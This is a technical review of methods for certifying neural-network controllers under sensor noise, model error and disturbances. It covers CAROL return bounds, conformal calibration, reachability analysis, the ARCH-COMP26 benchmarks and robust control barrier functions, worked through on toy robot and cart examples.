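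They also attacked the policies with false observations chosen to change the actions as much as possible. These attacks covered whole episodes and used the larger training limits. The table shows average returns over 100 episodes.

| Task | CAROL, no attack | CAROL, attacked | MBPO, attacked | SA-PPO, attacked | RADIAL-PPO, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,290 | 3,201 | 2,874 | 3,214 | 3,100 |
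| Ant | 5,697 | 5,362 | 406 | 5,327 | 4,479 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,822 | 3,962 | 2,315 | 3,232 | 3,410 |
| Walker2d | 3,784 | 3,774 | 3,616 | 4,444 | 3,023 |

CAROL did best on Ant and HalfCheetah, although its HalfCheetah returns varied widely. These results show that training for a certificate need not reduce performance much, but they do not extend the certificate to long episodes or large errors.

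### Estimating the model error

The theorem requires a limit on the model error in every state the policy could reach under attack. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the error over all states and actions is very difficult. They instead measured it on states that random policies visited and set ε to the 90th percentile of those errors.

The resulting value may be too small. A random Hopper policy usually falls over quickly, so it provides little data about fast, steady hopping. An observation adversary can also push a trained policy into states that neither random nor normal operation would reach.

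Conformal prediction is a common way to bound a model's error with a known confidence. The user runs n test episodes and records the largest model error in each. If α is the acceptable risk, the bound is the k-th smallest of these errors, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. For 99 episodes and α = 0.1, this is the 90th smallest. In a new episode from the same distribution, the error then stays within the bound throughout with probability at least 90%.

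Because such a bound covers the whole episode, the weight on C in CAROL's remainder would be 0.1 at any horizon, instead of 0.65 at 10 steps and 0.88 at 20. But ε would usually be larger, because the largest error in an episode is at least as large as the error at any one step.

Several recent control methods use conformal error bounds. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) uses them to calibrate a least-squares model, then computes reachable sets from the result. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) does something similar for a model that works on a compressed representation of camera images, and also tries to keep the system in regions that resemble the calibration data. Its guarantee still assumes that errors during operation follow the same pattern as those during calibration.

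That assumption can fail as soon as the policy changes. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this makes a safe system unsafe. A state x starts between 0 and 1 and must not fall below 0. The model predicts that x changes at rate u, where u is the control, but the true rate is −(1 + x)u, so x moves in the opposite direction from the prediction.

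The calibration policy always uses u = −0.3. This moves x away from 0, so every test is safe, and in 90% of tests lasting two time units the model error stays below 1.34. A new controller uses 1.34 as its safety margin. It sets u to at least 0.84 because the model predicts that this will push x up, but in the real system it pushes x down. From every starting point, x falls below 0 within 1.2 time units. The model error under the new controller is at least 2.5 from the start, so the bound of 1.34 never holds.

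To solve this problem, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues update the controller in rounds. After each round they measure the error under the current controller and add an allowance for how much it could grow under the next one. The allowance is proportional to the largest change in the control, by a factor that can grow exponentially with the horizon. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026) instead reweights the calibration data to match the conditions during operation. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues point out that such methods must estimate how likely each situation is during operation compared with calibration, and poor estimates can weaken the guarantee.

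For CAROL, recalibrating under the final policy would not be enough, because an attack also changes how the policy behaves. The allowance could in principle cover this change if one treats the attacked policy as a new policy and uses the largest change in action that an allowed observation error can cause. This is a suggestion based on the two methods, and neither paper carries it out.

### From model error to changed dynamics

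CAROL's ε covers the difference between the model and one real environment. Yang and colleagues leave deliberate changes to the dynamics for future work, but the same calculation can include some of them. Suppose the model is within ε of the training environment, and the next state in the deployment environment is within η of the next state in training for every state and action. By the triangle inequality, the model is then within ε + η of the deployment environment. Widening the boxes by this sum gives a joint bound, even if the change varies from step to step or depends on the observation errors.

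In the two-step example, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.2 lower the bound on the return from 4 to 3.4 if the model predicts rewards correctly. This bound is exact. As before, ε must be valid in every state the system can reach, and changed dynamics can take the system to states where nobody has tested the model.

A single limit η can also be larger than necessary. The loading robot's poor grip can add as much as half of each commanded move, so η must be half the largest possible command, even when the actual command is small. It is better to treat the grip as another variable with its own interval and multiply it by the command at each step.

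### Later work

Literature searches found no later method that certifies a return under both observation errors and changed dynamics. The table of verification tools in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) lists only three approaches that cover more than one step, all for safety properties.

Some later work computes bounds during training, as CAROL does, but proves something other than a return. *Canopy* (2024) uses intervals to train controllers for internet traffic and checks properties of their output at each step. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) uses CROWN at every training iteration to steer the reachable set towards a goal or away from obstacles. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) also uses reachable sets during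 learning, for dynamics that may be a neural network.

Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, train policies so that their safety can be proved over longer horizons. They start with policies that are provably safe for one step and gradually add steps, while continuing to train on states that were unsafe or nearly unsafe earlier. They also train separate policies for different starting regions. On five driving and drone tasks, they proved safety over horizons up to ten times as long as with earlier methods. Their proofs treat the neural network model as the true environment and assume correct observations.

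Other researchers learn a model of the camera instead of the dynamics. This matters for policies that act on images, because a limit on the error in each pixel describes a change in lighting poorly. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) trains a network to produce the image for a given state and physical conditions, such as lighting. The verifier then considers every condition within a stated range. The paper's formal definition of the system also includes bounded disturbances to the dynamics, so it covers uncertainty in both observations and dynamics.

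They tested the verifier on a simulated car that must brake in time. With an older image model, it classified every part of the state space as safe or unsafe, while the best earlier verifier had left 38% undecided. With their own model and colour images, it classified over 80%. These results hold for a real car only as far as the model reproduces what the car's camera would see. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) has the same limitation and leaves transfer to the real system for future work.

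These methods certify safety, but most could also bound a return with little extra work. A method that encloses all possible states and actions at each step can add up the lowest reward within each enclosure, as CAROL does. The sum is a lower bound on the return under any errors the enclosures cover. How long the bound stays useful depends mainly on how tightly the method encloses the states.

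## Can reachability analysis prove safety under sensor noise and disturbances together?

Reachability analysis can prove safety under sensor noise and disturbances together if both have known limits and the dynamics are otherwise known. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) shows how to do this for linear systems with neural network controllers. Newer tools handle nonlinear dynamics, but the benchmarks in the 2026 competition for these tools included no sensor noise.

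### The reach-avoid check

The forward reachable set Rₜ contains every state the system can occupy after t steps, given the possible starting states and the allowed errors. Rₜ₊₁ contains every state the system can reach in one step from a state in Rₜ. A reach-avoid check tests whether the last set lies entirely inside a goal region and whether every set lies entirely outside the regions to avoid. For the loading robot, the region to avoid is everything past the edge, and the goal is to finish on the platform within 0.5 m of the edge.

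Computing the exact reachable sets is usually intractable with a neural controller. Methods therefore compute an over-approximation, a simpler set (such as a box) that contains the true one. If the larger set passes the safety check, the true set does too. If the larger set fails, either the system is unsafe or the set is too loose to prove it safe. In a discrete-time model, the check does not cover what happens between steps.

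### One step with both kinds of noise

Everett and colleagues study the system

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + c + ωₜ, yₜ = Cᵀxₜ + νₜ, uₜ = π(yₜ),

where x is the state, y the measurement, and u the command from a neural network π. The matrices A, B and C and the vector c are known. The process noise ω and the measurement noise ν have unknown distributions, but each component stays within a known interval. The reachable sets cover every sequence of errors within these intervals. The proof therefore also holds against an adversary who sees everything and chooses both errors at each step.

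The method starts with a box of possible states and computes the next box in four steps:

1. It finds the range of possible measurements by adding the measurement noise to the values that the states in the box would give.
2. It uses CROWN to find two linear functions of y. Over the whole range of measurements, one never exceeds the network's output and the other never falls below it.
3. It substitutes these functions into the dynamics. To find the highest value of a state variable, it uses the upper function for commands that raise the variable and the lower function for commands that lower it. The result has the form Mx + n, where M combines A with the slope of the network's response and n includes the worst values of both noises.
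4. It finds the highest value of Mx + n over the box. For a box with centre m and half-width w, this is Mm + |M|w + n. The lowest value comes from the same calculation with the two linear functions exchanged.

These limits form the next box, and the process repeats.

The loading robot's policy is already linear, so it doesn't need the second step. Suppose the grip is known (g = 1), the camera can err by up to 20 cm, and a disturbance can change each move by up to 5 cm. The next distance from the edge is then

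d − (d + ν)/2 + ω = d/2 − ν/2 + ω.

If the robot starts 1 m from the edge, it is between 35 and 65 cm from the edge after one step and between 2.5 and 47.5 cm after two. It passes the check, so it earns its reward of 10 under every allowed combination of errors.

### Why the network and the dynamics belong in one calculation

A simpler method finds the range of possible commands, then applies every command in that range to every state in the box. For the robot, this gives the same first box, but the second box runs from 12.5 cm past the edge to 62.5 cm before it, so the check fails even though the robot is safe.

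The simpler method fails because it combines the shortest distance to the edge with the longest move. This combination cannot occur, since a robot close to the edge commands only a short move. At each step, before new noise is added, the uncertainty about the robot's position halves in the joint calculation but grows by half in the separate one.

Everett and colleagues measured this effect on a double integrator, a point mass whose state is its position and velocity. The test had no noise and covered five one-second steps. The controller was a network with two hidden layers of five neurons each, trained to imitate a model predictive controller, which plans several steps ahead before each action. To calculate the error, they divided the area of each computed set by the area of the smallest box around sampled states, then subtracted 1.

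| Method | Network and dynamics | Time | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN bounds on the command | Separate | 0.023 s | 654,556 |
| Interval bounds guided by simulation | Separate | 0.888 s | 70,218 |
| Linear program | Joint | 0.017 s | 1,590 |
| Linear program, starting set in 16 parts | Joint | 0.263 s | 34 |
| Semidefinite program | Joint | 42.6 s | 207 |
| Semidefinite program, starting set in 16 parts | Joint | 670 s | 12 |

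The linear program is the four-step method above. For boxes, the formula in the fourth step replaces a general solver and gives the same sets more than ten times as fast. The semidefinite program is an earlier method that describes the network more precisely but needs much more computation. It also slows down sharply for deeper networks. With ten hidden layers, it took more than 800 seconds, while the linear program took less than one second.

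An error of 34 is still large. It means the computed set has 35 times the area of the box around the samples, so its sides are about six times as long on average. The true error may be somewhat smaller, because the samples can miss extreme states.

How tight a reachable set must be depends on the property being checked. In *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, an earlier version of the work, Everett, Habibi and How (2021) tested whether four joint methods could prove that the system would reach a goal and avoid one region. Only the linear program without splitting failed to do so.

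### Splitting the starting set

Splitting the starting set into parts makes the linear functions fit the network better. Suppose the input to a ReLU can be anywhere from −1 to 3. The lowest straight line that stays above the ReLU over this range rises from 0 to 3, so at an input of 0 it gives 0.75 instead of the true value of 0. Splitting the range at 0 makes the ReLU exactly linear on each piece. The method computes reachable sets for each part of the starting set, and their union covers every possible trajectory.

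The parts can differ in size. A second version simulates sample trajectories and repeatedly halves the part whose computed sets extend furthest beyond the samples. The simulations only decide where to split, so a poor choice makes the sets looser but still valid.

Splitting works best with few state variables. Halving the range of every variable gives 4 parts for the double integrator, which has two variables, 64 for a system with six, and more than 10⁸¹ for a system with 270.

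Splitting the starting set also helps less under noise, because the noise widens each part's reachable set again at every step. *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) splits the sets again at every step, so the network's input ranges stay small.

### A quadrotor with noisy sensors and disturbances

Everett and colleagues tested measurement noise and process noise together on a simulated quadrotor with six state variables, three for position and three for velocity. A network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons controlled its pitch, roll and thrust. The measurement noise was up to 0.001 in each variable, and the process noise was up to 0.005 in each equation of motion. The horizon was 12 steps of 0.1 seconds.

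Computing all 12 sets took 0.11 seconds. The boxes enclosed the sampled trajectories, and Everett and colleagues judged them tight enough to be meaningful over the whole horizon. They show this result only in a plot and don't report a numerical error for the noisy case. The semidefinite method in the table above has no guarantee under worst-case noise.

This is a joint guarantee, but a narrow one. The noise is small, since a measurement error of 0.001 is one millimetre if positions are in metres. The model is linear because it treats the tangents of the pitch and roll angles as the commands, and it assumes A and B are exactly right. It also approximates continuous motion by steps of 0.1 seconds, so the range of ω would have to include the approximation error to cover the continuous system.

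The method can handle many more variables if it does not split the starting set. It took about 25 seconds on average for a 270-state model of part of the International Space Station. Everett and colleagues also compute sets backwards to find starting states from which the controller is certain to reach a goal. This backward analysis assumes no noise and perfect observations, so it does not guarantee safety under sensor noise and disturbances together.

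### From reachable sets to a return

Everett and colleagues compute sets of states and do not bound returns, but the lowest rewards within the sets add up to a return bound, as in CAROL. Let R̂ₜ be the computed set of states at step t and Ûₜ the range of commands. For every allowed sequence of errors,

return ≥ Σₜ γᵗ × (lowest r(x, u) over all x in R̂ₜ and u in Ûₜ).

If the reward also depends on the disturbance, the minimum includes that too.

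This bound can be too low even if every set is exact, because the lowest rewards at different steps may come from different trajectories. Suppose the loading robot instead earns one point for each metre it moves towards the edge, with the same camera errors and disturbances.

| Quantity | Return |
|---|---|
| Sum of the lowest rewards at each step | 0.375 |
| True worst case | 0.525 |
| Expected return if all errors average zero | 0.75 |

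The first move is at least 35 cm and the second at least 2.5 cm, which gives the sum of 0.375 m. These two minimum moves cannot occur together, because after a first move of only 35 cm, the robot is still 65 cm from the edge and commands a longer second move.

Calculating the total reward directly as a function of all the errors recovers the true worst case. For the robot, the total is 0.75 + ν₁/4 − ω₁/2 + ν₂/2 − ω₂, and its minimum is 0.525. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) describes a similar idea for sets, called one-shot reachability, which computes the set after several steps in a single calculation from the starting set. Applying the idea to returns is this report's suggestion. The calculation grows with every step, so it suits short horizons best.

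The gap between 0.525 and 0.75 has a different cause. A reachable set includes every possible error, however unlikely, so its bound holds in every episode. The same bound is therefore valid for the expected return, but it can be far below the actual value. CAROL gets a tighter bound by averaging over random noise in the dynamics, but the distribution of that noise must be known. If only the range of each error is known, and its distribution can change from step to step, the errors could take their worst values every time, and no higher bound on the expected return would be valid.

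### Nonlinear dynamics

Jafarpour and colleagues analyse nonlinear continuous-time systems whose disturbance can vary within a box. Their method encloses the possible states in a second box and computes how fast each side must move so that no trajectory can escape. A system with n state variables needs 2n equations, one for each side. Simulating these equations once gives a box that contains the state at every moment, including between control actions, apart from numerical integration error.

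They applied the method to a vehicle with four state variables (two position coordinates, heading and speed) and a disturbance to its driving force. Its controller chose a new action every 0.25 seconds. They also applied the method, without noise, to the quadrotor of Everett and colleagues. With the same 0.1-second steps, the boxes were very similar to those of the linear method.

Their controllers receive the exact state, but the method could also include sensor noise by widening only the box that goes into the network, as in CAROL. The amount of computation would hardly change, although the boxes would grow faster.

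*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, presents a more general approach for discrete-time systems. It treats one whole step, f(x, π(x)), as a single function and uses a network verifier to bound it over a box or polytope of states. Sensor noise ν and a disturbance ω could be added as inputs, so that the verifier bounds f(x, π(x + ν)) + ω. The tutorial's description of reachability does not include this small extension.

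*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* uses Taylor models for known equations of motion and linear bounds like those of CROWN for neural networks. Taylor models are polynomials with an interval for the remaining error. The method keeps the linear relations between variables when it combines the two, which avoids much of the loss in the separate analysis above. It is fast enough for planning during operation, and the experiments include a real pushing task.

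An older approach, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, calculates the worst outcome for every state by treating the disturbance as an opponent. It handles nonlinear dynamics directly, but the standard version needs a grid over all states, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) applies this approach to controllers without access to the exact state.

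### Unknown parameters

Everett and colleagues leave uncertainty in A and B for future work. The loading robot's unknown grip is one such uncertainty. As with CAROL, treating it as an additive error gives a looser bound than treating it as a separate variable.

Suppose the grip g is between 1 and 1.5 and the camera can err by up to 5 cm. The robot is safe for two steps, stopping 1.6 cm before the edge in the worst case. If ω represents the extra slide, the four-step method gives a worst case of 6.3 cm past the edge. The method combines the shortest distance with the longest slide, although a robot that close to the edge would command a shorter move.

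With g as a separate variable, the next distance is

d − g(d + ν)/2 = (1 − g/2)d − gν/2.

Bounding the right-hand side over the ranges of d, g and ν gives 1.6 cm, the exact answer. In larger systems, the analysis can treat an unknown parameter as an extra state variable that starts anywhere in its range and never changes. The dynamics then contain a product of two variables, so the analysis needs a nonlinear method even if the original system was linear.

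For polynomial dynamics, including such products, Everett and colleagues replace the linear program with a semidefinite one. They tested this on a Duffing oscillator, a spring whose stiffness changes as it stretches, with two state variables. The test included no noise and covered six steps of 0.3 seconds. The reachable sets were valid but noticeably looser than those for linear systems.

If the system's equations are unknown, the reachable sets have to be computed from data, as in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis Using Matrix Perturbation Theory* (Xie, Fawzy and colleagues, 2026). As with CAROL's model error, these sets are only as reliable as the assumptions that link the data to the system in operation.

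### The 2026 competition

The ARCH competition compares verification tools for neural controllers each year on shared problems and hardware. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) on 12 benchmarks. In every benchmark, the starting state is uncertain but the controller receives the exact state. The table shows a selection.

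| Benchmark | State variables | Horizon | Other uncertainty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s, 50 control steps | None | All four tools proved it safe |
| Unicycle | 4 | 10 s, 50 control steps | Disturbance of up to 0.0001 in acceleration | Three tools proved that it reaches the goal |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s, 50 control steps | None | Two tools proved that it reaches and holds its altitude |
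| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s, 40 control steps | None | No tool proved it safe |
| Cart with a pole | 4 | 10 s, 500 control steps | None | One tool succeeded, from a smaller starting set |

Only one of the 12 benchmarks, the unicycle, has a continuous disturbance, and that disturbance is tiny. JuliaReach also treats it as a constant of unknown size, so its proof does not cover a disturbance that changes over time.

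In an aircraft collision benchmark, the uncertainty in the dynamics comes from the pilot, who can respond with several different accelerations when a network advises climbing or descending. Covering every sequence of responses takes a lot of computation, so the tools considered fixed rules. For one initial descent rate, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that the aircraft stay apart for ten seconds if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration. They also found a near collision if the pilot always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closer together. Even a safety proof for the second rule would not cover every sequence, because the most dangerous choice at one step may lead to better advice at the next, and another sequence could be worse overall.

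The size of the starting set also affects what the tools can prove. For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach split the set into 1,024 parts and took almost an hour, while CORA took 33 seconds. JuliaReach succeeded only after the range of each uncertain variable was made 100 times smaller. For the cart-pole, CORA reduced each range to 40% of its original size. Sensor noise would make such problems harder because it adds new uncertainty at every step.

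Training a controller on whole sets of states can make it much easier to verify. In a navigation task with four state variables and a six-second horizon, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller from ordinary training and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets. JuliaReach could verify only the set-trained controller.

The controller's timing also affects the result. Most of the tools model a controller that updates its command at fixed intervals, whereas immrax models one that responds continuously. For a simple pendulum, the other three tools proved that the controller meets its specification, but immrax found that it does not under continuous control.

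These networks are small, with at most about a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The four tools' results were essentially the same as in 2025, although JuliaReach had become much faster on several problems.

### Controllers that see images

The measurement model y = Cᵀx + ν does not cover controllers that act on images, because an image is not a linear function of the state. Even a small 84 × 84 image gives the controller 7,056 inputs, so splitting the range of every pixel is impossible. Everett and colleagues list handling camera and lidar data as an open problem for their method.

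One solution is to replace the camera with an image-generating network, as Akinwande and colleagues did for the braking car. The network G produces an image from the state x and conditions z, and the controller π maps that image to a command. The combined function π(G(x, z)) has only a few inputs, so both linear bounds and splitting become practical again.

Extending such a proof to the real camera requires a limit on how much generated and real images can differ. Suppose that for every state the car can reach, some allowed z generates an image with every pixel within δ of the real camera's. Widening the generated image by δ before passing it to the controller would then be enough, just as CAROL widens its boxes to cover model error. A valid δ will probably be hard to find, because a puddle or shadow that the generator never produces could change many pixels by a large amount.

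## Can a controller enforce safety when both its state estimate and its model are wrong?

A controller can enforce safety despite both errors if each error has a known bound and the controller always has a command that is safe in every state the system might be in. The main tool is the barrier function, which gives a condition that the controller checks at every moment before it acts, whereas reachable sets enclose whole trajectories in advance. The barrier function's guarantee needs no fixed horizon.

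### Filtering a policy's actions

A barrier function h assigns a number to every state, nonnegative on a safe set and negative outside it. Most work on barrier functions uses continuous time and dynamics of the form

ẋ = F(x) + G(x)u,

where ẋ is the rate of change of the state x and u is the command. The controller may use only commands that satisfy

∇h(x)·[F(x) + G(x)u] + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

The first term is the rate at which h changes. In the second, α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, such as α(h) = h. Well inside the safe set, h is large and can decrease quickly. At the boundary, h is 0 and cannot decrease, so the system cannot leave the set.

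A safety filter applies this condition to a learned policy. Whenever the policy outputs a command that violates the condition, the filter substitutes the closest command that satisfies it. If the commands are unbounded, finding that command is a small optimization problem with one linear constraint, and *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) notes that it has a closed-form solution. The policy can be a neural network of any size, because the filter uses only its output.

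Suppose the robot on the loading platform now moves continuously, and its speed in metres per second is half the distance in metres that its camera shows. Let h be the true distance d to the edge, and let α(h) = h. With good grip and a perfect camera, the condition requires a speed of at most d. The policy's proposed speed is d/2, so the filter never intervenes.

### Subtracting for both errors

Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, extended the condition to controllers that know neither the dynamics nor the state exactly. "Output" here means a measurement, such as a camera image. The controller has models F̂ and Ĝ, whose errors are at most Δ_F and Δ_G. It also computes an estimate x̂ from each measurement, and the true state lies within Δ_X of it. A command u is acceptable if the following calculation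 gives at least 0:

1. Start with the ordinary condition, using the models and the estimate: ∇h(x̂)·[F̂(x̂) + Ĝ(x̂)u] + α(h(x̂)).
2. Subtract ‖∇h(x̂)‖ × (Δ_F + Δ_G‖u‖) for model error.
3. Subtract (L₁ + L₂‖u‖ + L₃‖u‖) × Δ_X for measurement error.

The amount in step 2 is an upper bound on how much faster h could fall than the models predict. It depends on the steepness of h and the size of the command, because a motor of unknown strength causes a larger error when the command is larger. Δ_G covers both the robot's unknown grip and the slightly strong actuator that destabilized Doyle's linear quadratic controller.

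Step 3 allows for the difference between the estimate and the true state. The constants L₁, L₂ and L₃ limit how fast the result of step 2 can vary among the states within Δ_X of x̂. L₁ applies to the terms without the command u, L₂ to the modelled effect of u on h, and L₃ to the allowance for errors in that effect. If the result of step 2 is large enough at the estimate, it cannot be negative at the true state.

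The theorem requires that an acceptable command exist for every measurement the safe set can produce, and that the controller's choice of command vary continuously with the measurement. A system that starts in the safe set then stays there under every allowed combination of errors, even if the errors change from moment to moment. If the set is closed and bounded, the system stays there forever. Lindemann and colleagues also assume that each measurement corresponds to exactly one state, so two different positions must never produce the same image.

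For the loading robot, let the grip lie between 1 and 1.5 and let the camera err by up to 20 cm. The model uses a grip of 1.25, so Δ_G is 0.25. The condition for forward motion becomes

speed ≤ (camera reading − 0.2)/1.5.

| Allowed errors | Highest speed at a reading of 1 m |
|---|---|
| None (grip of 1) | 1.00 m/s |
| Camera only | 0.80 m/s |
| Grip only | 0.67 m/s |
| Both | 0.53 m/s |

At a reading of 30 cm, the policy proposes 15 cm/s and the filter reduces it to 6.7 cm/s. In the worst case, the robot drives over the edge after about 2.4 seconds without the filter and never does with it.

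### Learning the barrier from safe driving

The robot's barrier function is obvious, but for many systems finding one is the hardest part. Lindemann and colleagues learn h from recordings of safe behaviour, such as a human driver's. They require h to be smooth, clearly positive at recorded states well inside the data, and clearly negative in a layer around the data. The expert's command must also satisfy the robust condition at every recording, with some margin, which shows that a safe command exists there.

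These checks cover only finitely many points, but they extend to the states in between if the points are close enough together, given how fast the functions vary. For example, suppose h is at most −0.05 at every sample in the outer layer and changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. Then h is negative throughout the layer if every state in it is less than 0.05 from one of these samples.

They tested the method in the driving simulator CARLA. The learned controller steered a car along its lane while a built-in controller set the speed. The training data came from a left turn driven by a conventional controller that knew the exact state. h was a network with layers of 32 and 16 neurons, and both model error limits were 0.1. Given the exact state, the learned controller drove from a range of starting positions on the training course and on a course not used in training. One run on the new course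 ended in a collision.

In a second test, an image network estimated the car's distance from its intended path, with an assumed error of at most 0.1. The controller still received the exact speed and heading error. Relative to the original controller's, its largest deviations from the path were bigger than in the first test.

The collision shows that at least one of the theorem's conditions failed. The car may have started outside the learned safe set, or the real errors may have exceeded 0.1. For neural networks, Lindemann and colleagues replace the strict requirements on h with penalties during training, and acknowledge that meeting every requirement may be impossible in practice.

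Their settings also make a full proof unlikely. In the camera test, the margin for the expert's commands was 0.01 and the allowed estimation error was 0.1. Under their density condition, even unlimited data would be enough for a proof only if the robust condition's value changed by at most 0.1 per unit of change in the state, but the constants they chose for step 3 allow changes ten times as fast.

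### When no action is safe

The loading robot can always back away from the edge, so it always has a safe command. *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2026) proves a general version of this for systems with one unlimited command and known dynamics. If a larger command raises h in every safe state, or lowers it in every safe state, a safe command exists however large the estimation error is.

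A system with danger on both sides has no such protection. Suppose a cart on a rounded ridge must stay within 1 m of the crest. At x metres from the crest it slides away at x metres per second, and the command u adds to this speed. These dynamics come from a scalar example by Nanayakkara and colleagues. Suppose also that a sideways push changes the speed by up to w metres per second, and that the position estimate is off by up to e metres.

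Each edge gets its own barrier function, 1 − x on the right and 1 + x on the left. With α(h) = h, the robust conditions are

−1 − 2x̂ + w + 2e ≤ u ≤ 1 − 2x̂ − w − 2e.

The position error counts twice because a cart further from the crest has less room left and slides faster. The table gives the safe commands when the sensor shows the cart exactly on the crest.

| Allowed errors | Safe commands (m/s) |
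|---|---|
| None | −1 to 1 |
| Push up to 0.2 m/s and position error up to 0.1 m | −0.6 to 0.6 |
| Push up to 0.6 m/s only | −0.4 to 0.4 |
| Position error up to 0.25 m only | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Push up to 0.6 m/s and position error up to 0.25 m | None |

In the last row, the cart might be 25 cm to the right while the push drives it further right, which would require a command of −0.1 or lower. It could equally be 25 cm to the left while the push drives it further left, which would require +0.1 or higher. No command meets both requirements, although the filter could still find one that works if only one of the two errors were present.

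An empty set of commands does not prove that the cart will fall, because the limit on how fast h may drop comes from α, which the designer chooses. With α(h) = 2h, the cart may approach an edge faster, and commands from −0.65 to 0.65 are safe in the last row.

The constants in step 3 can also exclude safe commands, as Nanayakkara and colleagues point out. Suppose the cart uses the single barrier function h = 1 − x² with α(h) = h, nothing pushes it, and the sensor places it at the crest with an error of up to 0.5 m. Checking every possible position shows that commands from −0.25 to 0.25 are safe. The condition of Lindemann and colleagues rejects them all because it assumes that the quantities involved change as fast everywhere as they do where they change fastest.

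### What newer methods cover

Most newer barrier methods address estimation error and treat the dynamics as known. The 2025 method of Nanayakkara and colleagues is a partial exception. It subtracts a term such as γ₁y + γ₂y² from the ordinary condition, where y measures how strongly the command affects h and the designer chooses γ₁ and γ₂. The designer needs to know the size of the errors only to work out what the controller guarantees.

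Suppose the actual command can differ from the intended one by up to a. If a is at most γ₁, the system still stays in the original safe set. If a is larger, the system stays in an inflated set, where α(h) can fall no lower than −(a − γ₁)²/(4γ₂). With α(h) = h, γ₁ = 0.2, γ₂ = 1 and a = 0.6, the lower limit is −0.04. If h is the distance to an edge in metres, the system could go up to 4 cm past the edge.

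This analysis covers estimation errors because they make the controller issue a different command from the one it would have chosen in the true state. A disturbance that acts like a wrong command, such as the push on the cart, adds to that deviation. If the command changes by at most K per unit of estimation error, then an estimation error of at most e and a disturbance of at most w produce a total deviation of at most Ke + w. This joint bound follows from the theorem on wrong commands. It does not cover errors in other parts of the dynamics, such as a force that the motor cannot oppose.

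*Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues, April 2026) gives a method for controllers that have both estimation errors and limits on their commands. The designer supplies a simple backup controller and a small set of states within which it is certain to keep the system. For a car, the backup could be to brake and then stay stopped.

During operation, the method predicts where the backup controller would take the estimated state over a fixed period and surrounds this path with an envelope that contains the true state. The filter keeps the system in states from which the whole envelope would stay safe and end in the backup set, so a safe command always exists, even when motor output is limited. Van Wijk and colleagues deliberately leave out disturbances to the dynamics. Their related work covers disturbances but assumes the state is known exactly, so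 neither version handles both errors.

Obstacle avoidance shows how estimation error alone makes safety hard to enforce. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, August 2026) compares two earlier approaches. One checks the barrier condition only at the estimated state and subtracts a safety term, but it tends to allow collisions as the error grows. The other requires a single command that is safe for every possible state, and it becomes too cautious when the robot cannot tell whether to pass an obstacle on the left or the right.

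Their compromise takes the worst case over possible states for the part of the condition that does not involve the command, but uses only the estimate for the part that does. This can accept unsafe commands. For the cart with h = 1 − x² and a position error of up to 0.5 m, it accepts every command at the crest, although only those from −0.25 to 0.25 are certain to be safe. A second check, made after the filter chooses a command, catches the unsafe ones, and in this example it passes exactly the commands in that range.

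Rober and colleagues also trained a network to replace the worst-case calculation, which made the filter faster and less cautious. In simulations of a point mass and a 12-state quadrotor, both of their methods avoided collisions, while other robust methods either collided or were too cautious. A four-legged robot with the learned filter crossed a field of obstacles despite errors in its position estimate that caused it to collide when using an ordinary barrier filter. This result is evidence that the learned filter performs well, but the filter has no formal guarantee.

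A filter that is correct at every moment can still lead the system to a state where no safe command exists. Nanayakkara and colleagues demonstrate this in the recursive framework (September 2026). Their simulated system had two state variables, each with an estimation error of up to 0.5, and had to stay outside an ellipse. A controller that chose the smallest safe command ran out of safe commands from several starting points.

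The method adds a second barrier function, which keeps the system where the command's effect on the first one has a known sign. If the command's effect on the second barrier can also change sign, the method adds a third, and so on. Two barriers are enough for the ellipse, and in effect they restrict the system to one side of the obstacle. The added barriers make the safe set smaller, and the method requires a single command without limits.

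The method gives no guarantee for the cart on the ridge. There, the command's effect on h = 1 − x² reverses at the crest, and the condition that makes the method work for the ellipse has the opposite sign. Intuitively, a vehicle can keep to one side of an obstacle, but a cart between two edges may have to push in either direction.

Disturbance estimators reduce uncertainty about the dynamics by comparing the system's actual motion with the predicted motion and attributing the difference to a disturbance. The filter then needs to allow only for the remaining uncertainty. Van Wijk and colleagues list these estimators among the ways to make robust filters less cautious. If an estimator could determine the push on the cart to within 0.1 m/s, the last row of the cart table would again have a range of safe commands, 0.8 m/s wide.

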